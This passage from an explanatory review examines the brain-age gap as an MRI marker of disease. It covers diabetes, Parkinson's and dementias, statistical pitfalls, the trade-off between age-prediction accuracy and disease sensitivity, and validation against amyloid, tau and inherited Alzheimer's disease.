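Type 2 diabetes matters more for a memory clinic, because many older patients have it. Dias, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling pathological ageing with brain age gap estimation*, trained five models on different versions of the T1-weighted scan. The 70 people with diabetes had gaps 5.6 to 8.5 years larger than those of controls, depending on the version. The difference was 7.4 to 10 years in 20 people with Alzheimer's disease and 1.5 to 2.8 years in 72 people with schizophrenia. A gap of +8 years would fit diabetes or Alzheimer's disease, and also Wilson disease, an inherited disorder that causes copper to build up in the body. *Atrophy related neuroimaging biomarkers for neurological and cognitive function in Wilson disease*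 reports a median gap of 9 years in patients with neurological symptoms, whose average age was only 43.

Diabetes may be a cause of the larger gap, not just associated with it. *Genome-wide analysis of brain age identifies 59 associated loci* used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, and found evidence that type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure both speed up brain ageing. If a patient has early Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and high blood pressure, the gap does not show how much each condition contributed to it.

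Estimating the gap separately for each brain region recovers some of the missing information. Kaufmann and colleagues trained additional models on individual regions. In schizophrenia, the frontal lobes showed the largest effect (d = 0.70), while the cerebellum and the deep structures below the cortex showed very little (d = 0.16). The effect in those deeper structures was large in dementia (d = 0.99) but also in multiple sclerosis (d = 0.81), so this regional gap would separate dementia from schizophrenia much better than from multiple sclerosis. The preprint *Regional brain aging patterns reveal disease-specific pathways of neurodegeneration* describes a model that estimates a gap for every voxel.

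### Parkinson's disease, Lewy body dementia and frontotemporal dementia

There is less evidence for the other neurodegenerative diseases, among which Parkinson's disease has the most. Teipel, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Brain age in genetic and idiopathic Parkinson's disease*, ran brainageR on 499 patients and 211 controls from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), an international long-term study. The patients' average gap was only 0.7 years larger than the controls', and the uncertainty interval included zero. With the same software, 187 Alzheimer's patients from ADNI had an average gap 5.9 years larger than that of their controls.

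*Brain age gap as predictor of disease progression in Parkinson's disease* (Hähnel, More and colleagues, 2025) found an average gap of 1.06 years with a different model, but its 451 patients also came from PPMI, so this is not an independent confirmation. The paper lists earlier estimates from 0.7 to 4.4 years. These may vary partly because some studies include more patients with cognitive problems than others. PPMI recruits people soon after diagnosis, and few of them have such problems. In *Advanced brain aging in Parkinson's disease with cognitive impairment*, the average gap based on grey matter was 7.1 years in 27 patients with cognitive impairment and 2.0 years in 34 without.

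Teipel and colleagues also studied 149 people without symptoms who carried a mutation in the LRRK2 gene, which raises the risk of Parkinson's disease. Their average gap was 1.1 years smaller than the controls', though this interval also included zero. Some earlier studies found enlarged brain regions in such carriers. A person at high risk of a brain disease could therefore have a reassuringly low gap. Teipel and colleagues consider the term "brain age" misleading at this symptom-free stage.

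Lewy body dementia involves clumps of the same protein as Parkinson's disease. *Neuropsychiatric symptoms and neuroimaging‐based brain age in mild cognitive impairment* (Sone, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) found a median gap of 5 years in 56 Japanese patients. Persson and colleagues had only 12 patients with the disease, and only 6 with frontotemporal dementia, in which the frontal and temporal lobes shrink first. The table compares each result with the gap the same team found in Alzheimer's disease. The figures from Sone and colleagues are medians and the others are averages.

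| Study | Disease | Patients | Gap (years) | Gap in Alzheimer's disease (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teipel and colleagues | Parkinson's disease | 499 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Chai and colleagues | Parkinson's disease | 244 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Sone and colleagues | Lewy body dementia | 56 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Persson and colleagues | Lewy body dementia | 12 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Persson and colleagues | Frontotemporal dementia | 6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |

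Age partly explains the large gap in frontotemporal dementia. Those six patients were about seven years younger than the other dementia patients, and younger people with dementia had larger gaps. Once Persson and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It was significant among patients aged 70 or under, but that comparison included only five people with frontotemporal dementia.

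Lee, Burkett and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning-based brain age prediction in normal aging and dementia*, met the same difficulty at the Mayo Clinic. The patients with frontotemporal dementia had the highest average gap of the four patient groups, and most of them had fallen ill early. The researchers also mapped where tissue changes were associated with a larger gap in each disease, and compared each map with one of normal ageing. On MRI, the correlation with normal ageing was 0.80 for mild cognitive impairment, 0.73 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.54 for Lewy body dementia and 0.49 for frontotemporal dementia. An equally large gap therefore looks less like advanced ageing in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease.

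### What can create or distort a group difference

Ordinary age bias can hide a real difference or create a false one when patients and controls differ in age. The gap also falls more steeply with age in people with dementia than in healthy people. In the Norwegian clinic, the correlation between gap and age was −0.50 in people with dementia and 0.09 in the others. Liang et al. found an effect size (d) of 1.45 in the youngest of three age groups of Alzheimer's patients, against 0.97 overall. A regression that assumes the same age slope for everyone cannot adjust for this properly, so the groups need to cover the same ages. Liang et al. and Kaufmann et al. both matched each patient group with controls of the same age and still included age and age squared as covariates.

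Sone and colleagues did not match their healthy controls to their patients. The patients had a median age of 78 or 79, while the 694 controls averaged about 50 and came from public databases outside the three Japanese centres. Any difference between the two groups could therefore partly reflect differences in scanners or populations. This matters less for the team's main question, which concerned symptoms among the patients, but it makes the 5-year figure for Lewy body dementia less reliable. A sound study takes patients and controls from the same sites, as ADNI does.

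The age-bias correction can itself remove a real effect if researchers fit it to the wrong people. Suppose a disease adds 5 years to the gap and the model has no age bias at all. Patients average 75 years of age and controls 65, the groups are of equal size, and ages within each group have a standard deviation of 5 years. A line fitted to everyone together will slope upwards, because the older people are the ones with the disease:

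slope = covariance of gap and age / variance of age = 12.5 / 50 = 0.25

Subtracting this line lowers the patients' brain-age gaps by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 years more than the controls', which removes half the disease effect. Fitting a separate line to each group is worse, because the average gap in both groups would then be exactly zero.

The remedy is to fit the line to healthy people only. Liang and colleagues fitted it to their training group, Lee and colleagues to the cognitively normal people in their study, and Teipel and colleagues to the controls of each cohort separately. Dias and colleagues fitted it to healthy people from a separate London hospital and kept age as a covariate in case some bias remained.

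Fitting a line to a study's own controls sets their average gap to zero, but that zero is only an estimate of the average gap in healthy people. Hähnel and colleagues tested whether their Parkinson's patients' average brain age differed from their average real age, which is the same as comparing their average gap with zero, and obtained a p-value of 0.0006. The zero came from 172 controls, whose gaps had a standard deviation of about 5.4 years, judging by their mean absolute error. Also allowing for the uncertainty in the controls' average raises the p-value to roughly 0.04.

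Controls can also be too healthy, as ADNI's strictly screened volunteers may be. PPMI accepts only controls who have no significant neurological disorder, no parent, sibling or child with Parkinson's disease, and a normal scan of the brain's dopamine system. This screening widens the difference between patients and controls, which makes the small Parkinson's result in PPMI more notable.

In the Norwegian data, d depended on the comparison group. It was 0.59 when people with dementia were compared with everyone else, including people with MCI. The published averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.98 when the comparison group is only the 45 people who had memory complaints but normal test results. Neither figure is adjusted for age. The higher figure is almost identical to the 2026 result for Alzheimer's disease, but the lower one is closer to the problem a doctor faces, since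 many people who come to a memory clinic without dementia have MCI.

Other illnesses and habits can differ between the groups too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression often also have alcohol or tobacco use disorders, and that they did not account for this. If half the schizophrenia patients and none of their controls had tobacco use disorder, and the effects were additive, tobacco alone would account for 0.36 of the observed d of 0.53. It is uncertain whether smoking itself raises the gap, because the more dependent smokers in the tobacco group had slightly smaller gaps. A sound study records such conditions in both groups and either adjusts for them or applies the same exclusions to both.

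Small samples make the size of an effect very uncertain. Dias and colleagues studied 20 Alzheimer's patients and 18 controls, and the test statistic for their minimally processed scans gives a d of about 1.6, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.3. Small studies also overestimate effects when researchers or journals favour significant results. A comparison of 20 patients with 20 controls is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the observed d is at least 0.64. If the true d for MCI is 0.45, every study of that size that finds a significantly raised gap overestimates d by at least 40 per cent.

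The early Alzheimer's literature fits this pattern but does not prove it. The systematic review *Factors associated with brain ageing* found five studies of the disease. Four had only 27 to 76 patients each and reported gaps significantly larger than in controls, by 5.4 to 10 years. Three of these four used ADNI, so they were not fully independent. The fifth had more patients and found that their brains looked younger than their age, but it did not test them against healthy controls.

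Selective reporting is possible in large studies too, because researchers choose among many models, brain measurements and corrections. Hähnel and colleagues reduced the risk by comparing three models and two corrections on healthy people alone, then using the most accurate combination for the patients. Publishing the analysis plan in advance would be a stronger safeguard. Liang and colleagues had no such plan, but they reported the null results for autism and ADHD alongside the positive ones. They also repeated the analysis with functional MRI and found almost no differences between patients and controls in any diagnosis, though this result is missing from the abstract.

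## Why the most accurate age predictor may be the worse disease marker

Experiments since 2020 suggest that choosing the model that best predicts the ages of healthy people can be a mistake, because beyond a certain point a lower MAE has often come with a smaller difference between patients and controls. Researchers commonly choose models this way, as Hähnel and colleagues did when selecting one of three for their Parkinson's study. The rule is appealing because accuracy in healthy people can be measured without patients, and a model that misjudges healthy brains seems unlikely to do better with sick ones.

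### Moderate fits and tight fits

Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepBrainNet and raised this problem in *MRI signatures of brain age and disease over the lifespan*. They compared versions of the model with a loose, a moderate and a tight fit to age, using each to calculate brain-age gaps for 353 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 833 with MCI from ADNI, 387 people with schizophrenia and 204 with depression, along with controls for each group. The moderate fit separated patients from controls significantly better than the tight fit in two of the four groups. They reasoned that a very tight fit leaves little information in the gap beyond age, while a very loose fit makes the gap noisy.

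Support from two of four groups is modest, and a "moderate" fit is hard to turn into a rule. Sihag, Mateos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable Brain Age Prediction using coVariance Neural Networks* that the best degree of fit on one dataset may not be the best on another.

Hahn, Fisch and colleagues (2021) objected in a reply in the same journal, *From “Loose Fitting” to High-Performance, Uncertainty-Aware Brain-Age Modelling*. A gap is supposed to measure departure from normal ageing, and a model that fits healthy people badly may not describe normal ageing at all. The same group later published MCCQRNN, one of the networks in the spaceflight study, which gives a range of uncertainty with each predicted age, so a gap of +6 years counts for less if the range is wide. *An Uncertainty-Aware, Shareable and Transparent Neural Network Architecture for Brain-Age Modeling* reports lower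 errors than existing models. It also gives two examples in which allowing for uncertainty prevented spurious associations and made unusual ageing easier to detect.

Jirsaraie, Gorelik and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies*, tested whether a model's accuracy was related to how strongly its brain-age gap was associated with participants' other characteristics, such as a diagnosis, a test score or physical fitness. They used 55 models from ten studies that had each reported both measures for several models. They rescaled the errors within each study so that the best model scored 1 and the worst 0, converted every association to a correlation, and found no relationship between accuracy and strength of association (β = −0.02, p = 0.73). In one study the less accurate models had significantly stronger associations, and none of the others showed a clear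 trend.

The null result may hide effects in both directions. The review used the absolute size of each correlation, so a model that made patients' brains look younger than controls' would have counted as useful. Most of the 13 outcomes were not brain diseases. The models also differed in the type of scan they used, so the review did not compare tighter and looser fits to the same data. In *Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition*, Tetereva and Pat compared 26 models on the same older adults and found that the better age predictors were not necessarily better indicators of thinking ability.

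### Experiments in UK Biobank

Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity for disease*, ran the most systematic test, using T1-weighted scans from 46,381 UK Biobank participants. They trained three models on 27,538 people who had no psychiatric or neurological diagnosis before or after the scan. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, used about 1,400 precomputed measurements of brain regions. The other two, a convolutional ResNet with 46.2 million weights and a SWIN transformer with 10.1 million, used the whole image.

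The team then compared patients with controls of the same sex and similar age, education, income, neighbourhood and genetic ancestry. The samples were 1,146 for depression, 1,007 for sleep disorders, 495 for alcohol dependence, 327 for epilepsy, 126 for bipolar disorder and 95 for Parkinson's disease. The team also made three other comparisons, on fluid intelligence, recent severe stress and social support. None of the conditions was Alzheimer's disease or MCI.

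Ridge regression was the least accurate of the three models and gave the largest effect sizes. Its simplicity may not be the reason, because the ridge model and the networks had different inputs. The team got stronger evidence by changing one thing at a time within the same network. For depression, their largest clinical sample, they tried three ordinary ways of making a network more accurate: more training data, longer training, and keeping the best of several random starts. All three lowered the effect size for both the ResNet and the transformer, and most of the other conditions showed similar patterns.

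These results are consistent with those of Siegel and colleagues, from the same group, who found that effect sizes hardly differed between a convolutional network and a transformer with almost identical MAEs.

The team next varied the penalty in ridge regression. Ridge picks the weights that minimise

sum of squared age errors + α × sum of squared weights

A larger penalty, α, forces the model's weights to be smaller. Researchers usually choose the α that best predicts age in people held out of the training data. Here, that value was about 1,000. Schulz and colleagues also tested larger values. They cut the training group to 5,000 people, so that the effects of both too much and too little penalty would be visible, and drew that group ten times. In every condition, raising α beyond its best value for age increased both the errors and the effect sizes, though the effect sizes often peaked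 at an intermediate penalty and then fell.

An α of about 100,000, a hundred times the usual choice, worked best for depression, alcohol dependence, epilepsy, sleep disorders and stress. Parkinson's disease, the only neurodegenerative disease in the study, was not among them. Its sample was also so small that the 95 per cent margin of error on its effect size (d) is at least 0.28 either way. The published uncertainties mostly describe variation between trained models and leave out the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the study.

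The extra penalty also changed which features contributed most to the model's predictions. The team measured this with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its input features. At the penalty that was best for age, the leading features included the volume of the pons (part of the brainstem), the contrast between grey and white matter in part of the parietal lobe, and the volume of cerebrospinal fluid. At the penalty that was best for disease, the leading features included total and cortical grey matter volume.

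Epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, show a similar pattern. Schulz and colleagues cite work in which the clocks' link with mortality weakened as they became better at predicting age. Later clocks, such as GrimAge and DunedinPACE, correlate less closely with age but better predict outcomes including dementia.

### How a lower error can hide a disease

A model with only two features shows how this can happen. Suppose each feature is already in years. Feature A equals a healthy person's age plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the disease has no effect on it. Feature B has 6 years of noise, independent of A's, and the disease adds 6 years to it. The model takes a weighted average:

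predicted age = w × A + (1 − w) × B

In healthy people, the variance of the error is

9w² + 36(1 − w)²

which is smallest at w = 36 / (9 + 36) = 0.8. Training on healthy people therefore puts a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, because B is the noisier guide to age. In patients, the disease raises the prediction by only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 years. The general formula for the effect size is

d = 6(1 − w) / √(9w² + 36(1 − w)²)

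| Weight on A | Weight on B | MAE (years) | Added by disease (years) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.14 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 2.45 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.68 | 3.0 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.79 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

Moving from the most accurate weights to equal weights raises the MAE by half a year and doubles the effect size. Using B alone gives the largest d, 1.0, with an MAE more than twice the minimum. The first and third rows have nearly the same MAE, yet the first model cannot detect the disease at all. The MAE measures how well the features are weighted for predicting age, but it doesn't show which features the disease affects.

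The third row is what a very heavy ridge penalty would produce if the training group's ages had a standard deviation of 8 years. As α grows, each weight depends more and more on how well that feature predicts age by itself, and less on whether another feature does the job better. B therefore regains much of the weight it had lost to A. (Heavy penalties also shrink all the predictions towards the average age, but age-bias correction removes that shrinkage and leaves d as it was.)

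The penalty also favours features that rise and fall together. A weight of 1 on a single regional volume adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, but splitting that weight equally across ten similar volumes adds only 0.1. A heavily penalised model therefore tends towards an average over the whole brain, which probably explains the shift to total grey matter volume.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that undiagnosed illness in the "healthy" training group makes the problem worse. If some of those people have early disease, B becomes an even noisier guide to age and the model gives it less weight. In the example this effect is small, and most of the loss in d comes from ordinary differences between healthy people. If 10 per cent of the training group had the disease, the variance of B would rise from 36 to about 39, its weight would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, and d would fall from 0.45 to 0.42.

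The preprint *Reconsidering Brain Age* extends the argument to how fast individual brains change, which researchers can test only by repeating scans over years.

The trade-off disappears if the disease affects the brain exactly as ageing does. Suppose it adds 6 years to both A and B. Every weighted average then rises by 6 years, so the model with the smallest error has the largest effect size, d = 6/2.68 = 2.2, and accuracy is the right criterion. When a less accurate model separates patients better, the disease must therefore be changing the brain in a pattern different from that of normal ageing. Such a result is evidence against interpreting the gap as "accelerated ageing".

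### Does the trade-off apply to Alzheimer's disease?

Alzheimer's disease may be closer to the second case than the first. Jirsaraie and colleagues found in their review that the most accurate models, which combined several types of scan, also had the largest effect sizes for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. They note that brain-age models already give heavy weight to the hippocampus and the amygdala, which Alzheimer's disease damages. These structures correspond to feature A in the example. The evidence is thin, though, because only one of the ten studies included Alzheimer's disease.

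The comparison by Dular and Špiclin points weakly the other way. ResNet was the most accurate of their five architectures and gave the smallest average gap in Alzheimer's dementia, while the two least accurate, 2D VGG and SFCN, gave the largest. The rank correlation between MAE and average gap is 0.8, but five models are too few for this to be significant, and the average gaps differ by less than the margin of error on each.

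Bashyam and colleagues tested Alzheimer's dementia and MCI directly, but they compared only three degrees of fit and found a gain in only two of their four patient groups. Schulz and colleagues tested a long series of penalties on one training set, and repeating that experiment with dementia patients would settle the question.

### Covariance neural networks

One proposed remedy is a model whose structure, rather than its age error, justifies the gap. Sihag and colleagues criticise what they call performance-driven models, which developers judge by their MAE in healthy people, and argue for examining how the prediction error arises and which brain regions produce it. Their covariance neural network starts with a table, C, of how the thickness of each pair of cortical regions varies together across people. If two regions tend to be thin in the same people, their entry in the table is large.

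The network's basic operation mixes each region's thickness with that of the regions related to it. If x is the list of one person's measurements, the output is

z = h₀x + h₁Cx + h₂C²x + …

Multiplying by C replaces each region's value with a weighted sum over all the regions that vary with it, and multiplying again spreads the information further. Training sets only the h values, which are the same for every region, so the network can be very small. The 2023 version had 290 trainable weights for 148 regions. Its last layer outputs one number per region, and the predicted age is the average of these numbers. Subtracting the predicted age from a region's number shows whether that region pushes the prediction up or down, so the method doesn't need separate explanation maps, which can change from one training run to the next.

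The design limits what the model can learn. All powers of C share the same principal components, so a filter can only strengthen or weaken whole patterns of variation and cannot adjust one region independently. In healthy people, the alignment between the regional contributions and the largest pattern was 0.987, where 1 is an exact match. This constraint probably acts somewhat like a heavy ridge penalty.

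The 2023 model predicts age barely better than guessing the average age for everyone. Sihag and colleagues trained 100 copies on healthy people from OASIS-3, and the average MAE in held-out healthy people was 5.82 years, compared with about 6.1 for guessing. Yet the brain-age gap averaged 3.54 years in 194 people at various stages of Alzheimer's disease and 0 in the 611 healthy people, with a d of 0.94. The regions that most consistently raised the patients' gaps included the entorhinal cortex and its neighbours in the temporal lobe, where much of the early damage occurs. Untrained copies of the network identified these regions far less consistently, which suggests that learning to predict age helped the model identify them.

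That d needs some caution because most of the 611 healthy people were also in the training data, which tends to make their gaps smaller and less variable. Sihag and colleagues also calculated C from patients and healthy people together, and the group difference shrank slightly when they used healthy people alone.

The ADNI result is cleaner because the model was not trained on any of those people. The average gap in Alzheimer's dementia was 4.66 years, with a d of about 1.4. Among 70 patients with dementia, the gap also rose with a standard clinical severity score (correlation 0.35).

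The same small set of weights can be used with different brain maps. Networks trained on cortical maps with 100, 300 or 500 regions had MAEs between 5.38 and 5.61 years whichever map they were tested on. The team also proved that, provided the filters respond smoothly, a network's output changes little when a new sample of people gives a slightly different C, and that the possible change shrinks as the sample grows.

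These results show that a model can be nearly useless for predicting age and still separate dementia patients from healthy people. They are weaker evidence that such a model does this better than an accurate one. Liang et al. and Kaufmann et al. both found a d of about 1 with conventional models, but in different groups of people. A fair comparison would run both kinds of model on the same patients.

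### Tracing an effect size back to the training data

A second remedy keeps the ordinary model and changes the people who train it. In September 2026, Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, described a way of asking, for each person in the training set, how much the effect size would change if that person were left out:

score of person j = d without person j − d with everyone

Retraining the model 40,000 times, leaving out one person each time, would be slow for most kinds of model. For ridge regression, a formula closely approximates how the weights would shift without a given person, and those shifts can be used to calculate the change in the patients' and controls' gaps and in d. When the team checked this approximation against exact retraining, the two methods disagreed on fewer than 50 of the roughly 4,000 people with the highest scores.

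They split the patients and their matched controls into two halves, calculated the scores from one half, and measured d only in the other. They then removed the top-scoring 10 per cent of the training set, retrained the model, and compared the result with the result of removing a random 10 per cent. The age model used MRI measurements for two diseases and molecules in the blood for the other two.

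| Disease | Data | d, full training set | d, random 10% removed | d, top-scoring 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | MRI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | MRI | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Blood | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| Chronic kidney disease | Blood | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The gain appeared in all ten repetitions for every disease. In multiple sclerosis, the patients' average gap rose from 3.3 to 5.2 years, while the MAE in healthy controls stayed at 3.16. For the blood-based models, the controls' MAE fell by about a year. A model can therefore become more sensitive to disease without predicting healthy people's ages less accurately.

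Snel and Schulz think the removed people had early or undiagnosed illness. In three of the four diseases, they had a higher body mass index, more inflammation, higher blood sugar and worse self-rated health than others of the same age and sex. But the differences are small. The largest, for long-term blood sugar in the diabetes analysis, was a d of 0.16, so the two groups overlapped by about 94 per cent. The diabetes figure was more than three times that of any other disease.

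Undiagnosed multiple sclerosis cannot explain the MRI result. Only 168 of some 45,000 people in the imaging sample had the diagnosis, so the 4,000 people removed can hardly have been undiagnosed cases. Many may have healthy brains that happen to resemble those of patients. Removing them makes the relevant brain measurements appear to vary less among healthy people, so the model gives those measurements more weight. The team's control, removing people at random, does not distinguish this explanation from theirs, because under both it matters who is removed.

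The explanation also matters for fairness. In the kidney disease analysis, the removed people differed from the rest more by ethnicity than by any health marker, and Snel and Schulz say they cannot tell whether this is a clinical signal or a bias. Their method has been tried only with ridge regression, in one biobank, and never on Alzheimer's disease.

### What a looser model gives up

The shift towards total grey matter volume suggests that brain age may be unnecessary for interpreting the UK Biobank results. If a heavily penalised model mostly measures how much grey matter a person has, a researcher could instead compare that volume directly with the norm for the person's age.

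Whole-brain measures also suit some diseases better than others. In MCI, thinning is mostly confined to a few regions. Suppose a disease thins only 5 of 68 cortical regions, by one standard deviation each, and thickness in any two regions has a correlation of 0.4. Each of the five regions then has a d of 1, but average thickness across all 68 has a d of only about 0.1. A penalty that works well for depression or alcohol dependence, which may affect the brain more diffusely, could hide early Alzheimer's disease.

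A brain-age model tuned for effect size is also no longer a neutral norm. A standard model is trained without any patients, so nothing in its training guarantees a difference between patients and controls. If researchers choose the penalty or the training set because it widens that difference, they are using the diagnosis to train the model. The best setting also varies between diseases, so the same person could have one brain age for depression and another for epilepsy. And if the aim is to separate patients from controls, a classifier can be trained directly on both groups. Bashyam and colleagues built such classifiers by continuing DeepBrainNet's training on patients and controls, and found them more accurate than classifiers trained from scratch.

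Schulz and colleagues answer Hahn's objection by distinguishing a constrained model from one that is not fully trained. A network stopped early in training still contains partly random features, which may pick up disease by accident. A ridge model with a heavy penalty is fully trained and has learned a real, if crude, pattern of ageing from healthy people alone. This justifies the model but not the choice of penalty, which depended on patient data.

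Choosing the model version with the largest effect size can also exaggerate that effect. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model on 100 patients and 100 controls, and the true effect size (d) is 0.45 for all of them. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.14. Because every version is run on the same people, the errors will be similar, say with a correlation of 0.8. The best of the 20 will, on average, show a d of about 0.57. The effect sizes that Schulz and colleagues report at the best penalty for each condition may be inflated in this way, although the steady rise across many penalties is unlikely to be chance.

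Snel and Schulz scored on one half of the patients and tested on the other, which keeps the inflation out of the reported figure but does not prevent overfitting. With only 84 multiple sclerosis patients to score on, optimizing d directly gave a smaller gain in the other half than optimizing the difference in average gaps (0.87 against 0.93). The simpler target was less sensitive to the noise in a small group.

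Normative modelling in its usual form avoids both problems. Researchers use data from healthy people to estimate how each brain measurement varies at a given age and sex, then report how far a person departs from the norm on each one. In the two-feature example, the average patient would match healthy people on A and be one standard deviation above them on B, so the full effect of the disease (d = 1.0) would be visible even though no patient data went into the model. The drawback is that each person gets many scores instead of one. With 68 regions and a threshold that 5 per cent of healthy people cross in each, a healthy person would have three or four abnormal regions on average.

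## Checking the gap against amyloid, tau, autopsy and cognition

Comparisons between patients and healthy people depend on doctors' diagnoses, which are sometimes wrong when based on symptoms alone. Hwang, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration from typical brain ageing using machine learning*, checked diagnoses against amyloid tests in four long-term American studies. By their strict cut-offs, 85 per cent of scans from participants diagnosed with Alzheimer's came from people who were clearly amyloid-positive. Only 56 per cent of scans from cognitively normal participants came from people who were clearly amyloid-negative, so both groups were mixed in amyloid status.

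Amyloid and tau allow a stricter test of the brain-age gap because researchers can measure both proteins without using the shape of the brain. If the gap reflects Alzheimer's disease, it should be larger in people with more of either protein.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | PET scan with a tracer that binds to plaques, or amyloid-β in spinal fluid, which falls as plaques form | Plaques between nerve cells, often many years before symptoms |
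| Tau | PET scan, or phosphorylated tau in spinal fluid or blood | PET shows tangles inside nerve cells; the fluid tests change earlier |
| Neurofilament light (NfL) | Spinal fluid or blood | Damage to nerve fibres from any cause |
| Autopsy | Microscope examination after death | Which disease proteins were in the brain |
| Cognitive tests | Tests of memory, attention and reasoning | How well a person thinks, whatever the cause |

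A link between the brain-age gap and amyloid or tau would be stronger evidence that the gap reflects Alzheimer's disease in particular than a link with neurofilament light (NfL) or cognition, which many other illnesses also affect.

### Amyloid and tau before dementia

*Biological brain age prediction using machine learning on structural neuroimaging data* (Cumplido-Mayoral, García-Prat and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these tests. The team trained separate models for women and men on regional brain measurements from 22,661 people in UK Biobank, then calculated gaps for 2,314 people from ADNI, OASIS, the European EPAD study and ALFA+, a study in Barcelona. These participants were all cognitively normal or had MCI, because the team wanted to know whether the gap responds to the disease before dementia.

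The table gives Cohen's d for each comparison, adjusted for age and sex. The comparison group for APOE ε4, the main genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, has two copies of the common ε3 version.

| Comparison | d, cognitively normal | d, MCI |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal against normal amyloid | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Abnormal amyloid only, against both proteins normal | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Abnormal amyloid and tau, against both normal | 0.30 | 0.72 |
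| APOE ε4 carriers against non-carriers | 0.17 | 0.28 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but those in cognitively normal people are small. At a d of 0.22, a randomly chosen person with abnormal amyloid has a larger gap than one with normal amyloid only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent in MCI. The gap rose with disease stage, as the team expected, but most of the rise came with abnormal amyloid, and abnormal tau added little.

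Small studies will usually miss an effect of 0.22. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 320

This may be why earlier results disagreed. For example, *Multimodal brain age estimates relate to Alzheimer disease biomarkers and cognition* (Millar, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) found links between the structural gap and Alzheimer's markers in people with cognitive impairment but not in cognitively normal people.

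The larger study's pooled regression adjusted for age and sex but not for cohort. This could exaggerate the link, because the model's MAE was 4.3 years in ALFA+ and 7.2 in ADNI, so its offset probably differed between cohorts. However, Cumplido-Mayoral and colleagues also analysed each cohort separately and report consistent results.

For continuous measures the team used Cohen's f², which converts to a share of the variation left after accounting for age and sex:

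share = f² / (1 + f²)

NfL in blood explained 2.3 per cent of the remaining variation in the gap in cognitively normal people (f² = 0.024) and 4.4 per cent in people with MCI (f² = 0.046). NfL in spinal fluid was not significantly linked to the gap in cognitively normal people, although the uncertainty interval is wide enough to include a weak link. The link with blood NfL was significant in women and not in men, but the difference between the sexes was not significant, so these results are poor evidence that the gap works differently in men.

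The gap was also larger in people with more white matter hyperintensities, bright patches on MRI that usually come from disease of the brain's small blood vessels. These accounted for 2.7 per cent of the remaining variation in the gap in cognitively normal people and 3.8 per cent in MCI. A d of 0.22 for amyloid corresponds to at most 1.2 per cent, and a d of 0.67 to at most 10 per cent. Before symptoms appear, the gap is at least as strongly related to blood vessel disease as to amyloid.

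### Families with inherited Alzheimer's disease

Older people often have several brain diseases at once, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to any one of them. Studying autosomal dominant Alzheimer's disease avoids most of this problem. The disease results from a mutation in one of three genes, and carriers usually fall ill in middle age, before other diseases of ageing are common. Because relatives with the same mutation tend to fall ill at similar ages, researchers can estimate how many years remain before a healthy carrier develops symptoms.

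Millar, Ances and McDade (2023) led a study of families with inherited Alzheimer's disease, using ComBat to remove differences between sites. They ran DeepBrainNet on scans from 257 mutation carriers, 74 of whom had symptoms, and 179 relatives without a mutation. The average gap was 13.4 years larger in carriers with symptoms than in non-carriers (d = 1.72). Bashyam and colleagues had found a d of 1.26 for the same network in ordinary Alzheimer's disease. The inherited form may cause more atrophy, but Millar and colleagues also suggest that the same loss of tissue may add more years to the gap at age 46, when little atrophy is normal, than at 75. If so, each year of gap might represent different amounts of damage at different ages.

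As a group, the 183 carriers without symptoms did not differ significantly from the non-carriers in brain-age gap. Most were many years from their expected onset, with an average of 14. When the team arranged everyone by expected onset, the carriers' gaps began to differ from the non-carriers' about seven years before onset.

| Marker | Correlation with the gap, carriers without symptoms | Correlation with the gap, carriers with symptoms |
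|---|---|---|
| Amyloid PET | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Amyloid ratio in spinal fluid | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Phosphorylated tau in blood | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| NfL in blood | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Overall cognitive score | −0.25 | −0.61 |

These correlations are much stronger than the associations in Cumplido-Mayoral's cohorts, partly because the mutation carriers were at different stages. Amyloid, tau, NfL, atrophy and memory all worsen over time in carriers, so any two of them will correlate across people at different stages. The regressions adjusted for sex, education and APOE but not for expected years to onset, so the correlation of 0.55 does not show that, of two carriers at the same stage, the one with more NfL would have the larger gap.

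### What an ordinary gap mixes together

Hwang and colleagues point out that an ordinary brain-age model could give the same raised gap to a person with Alzheimer's disease and an otherwise youthful brain as to a person without the disease whose brain has aged quickly for other reasons. They tried to build a model that would tell the two apart.

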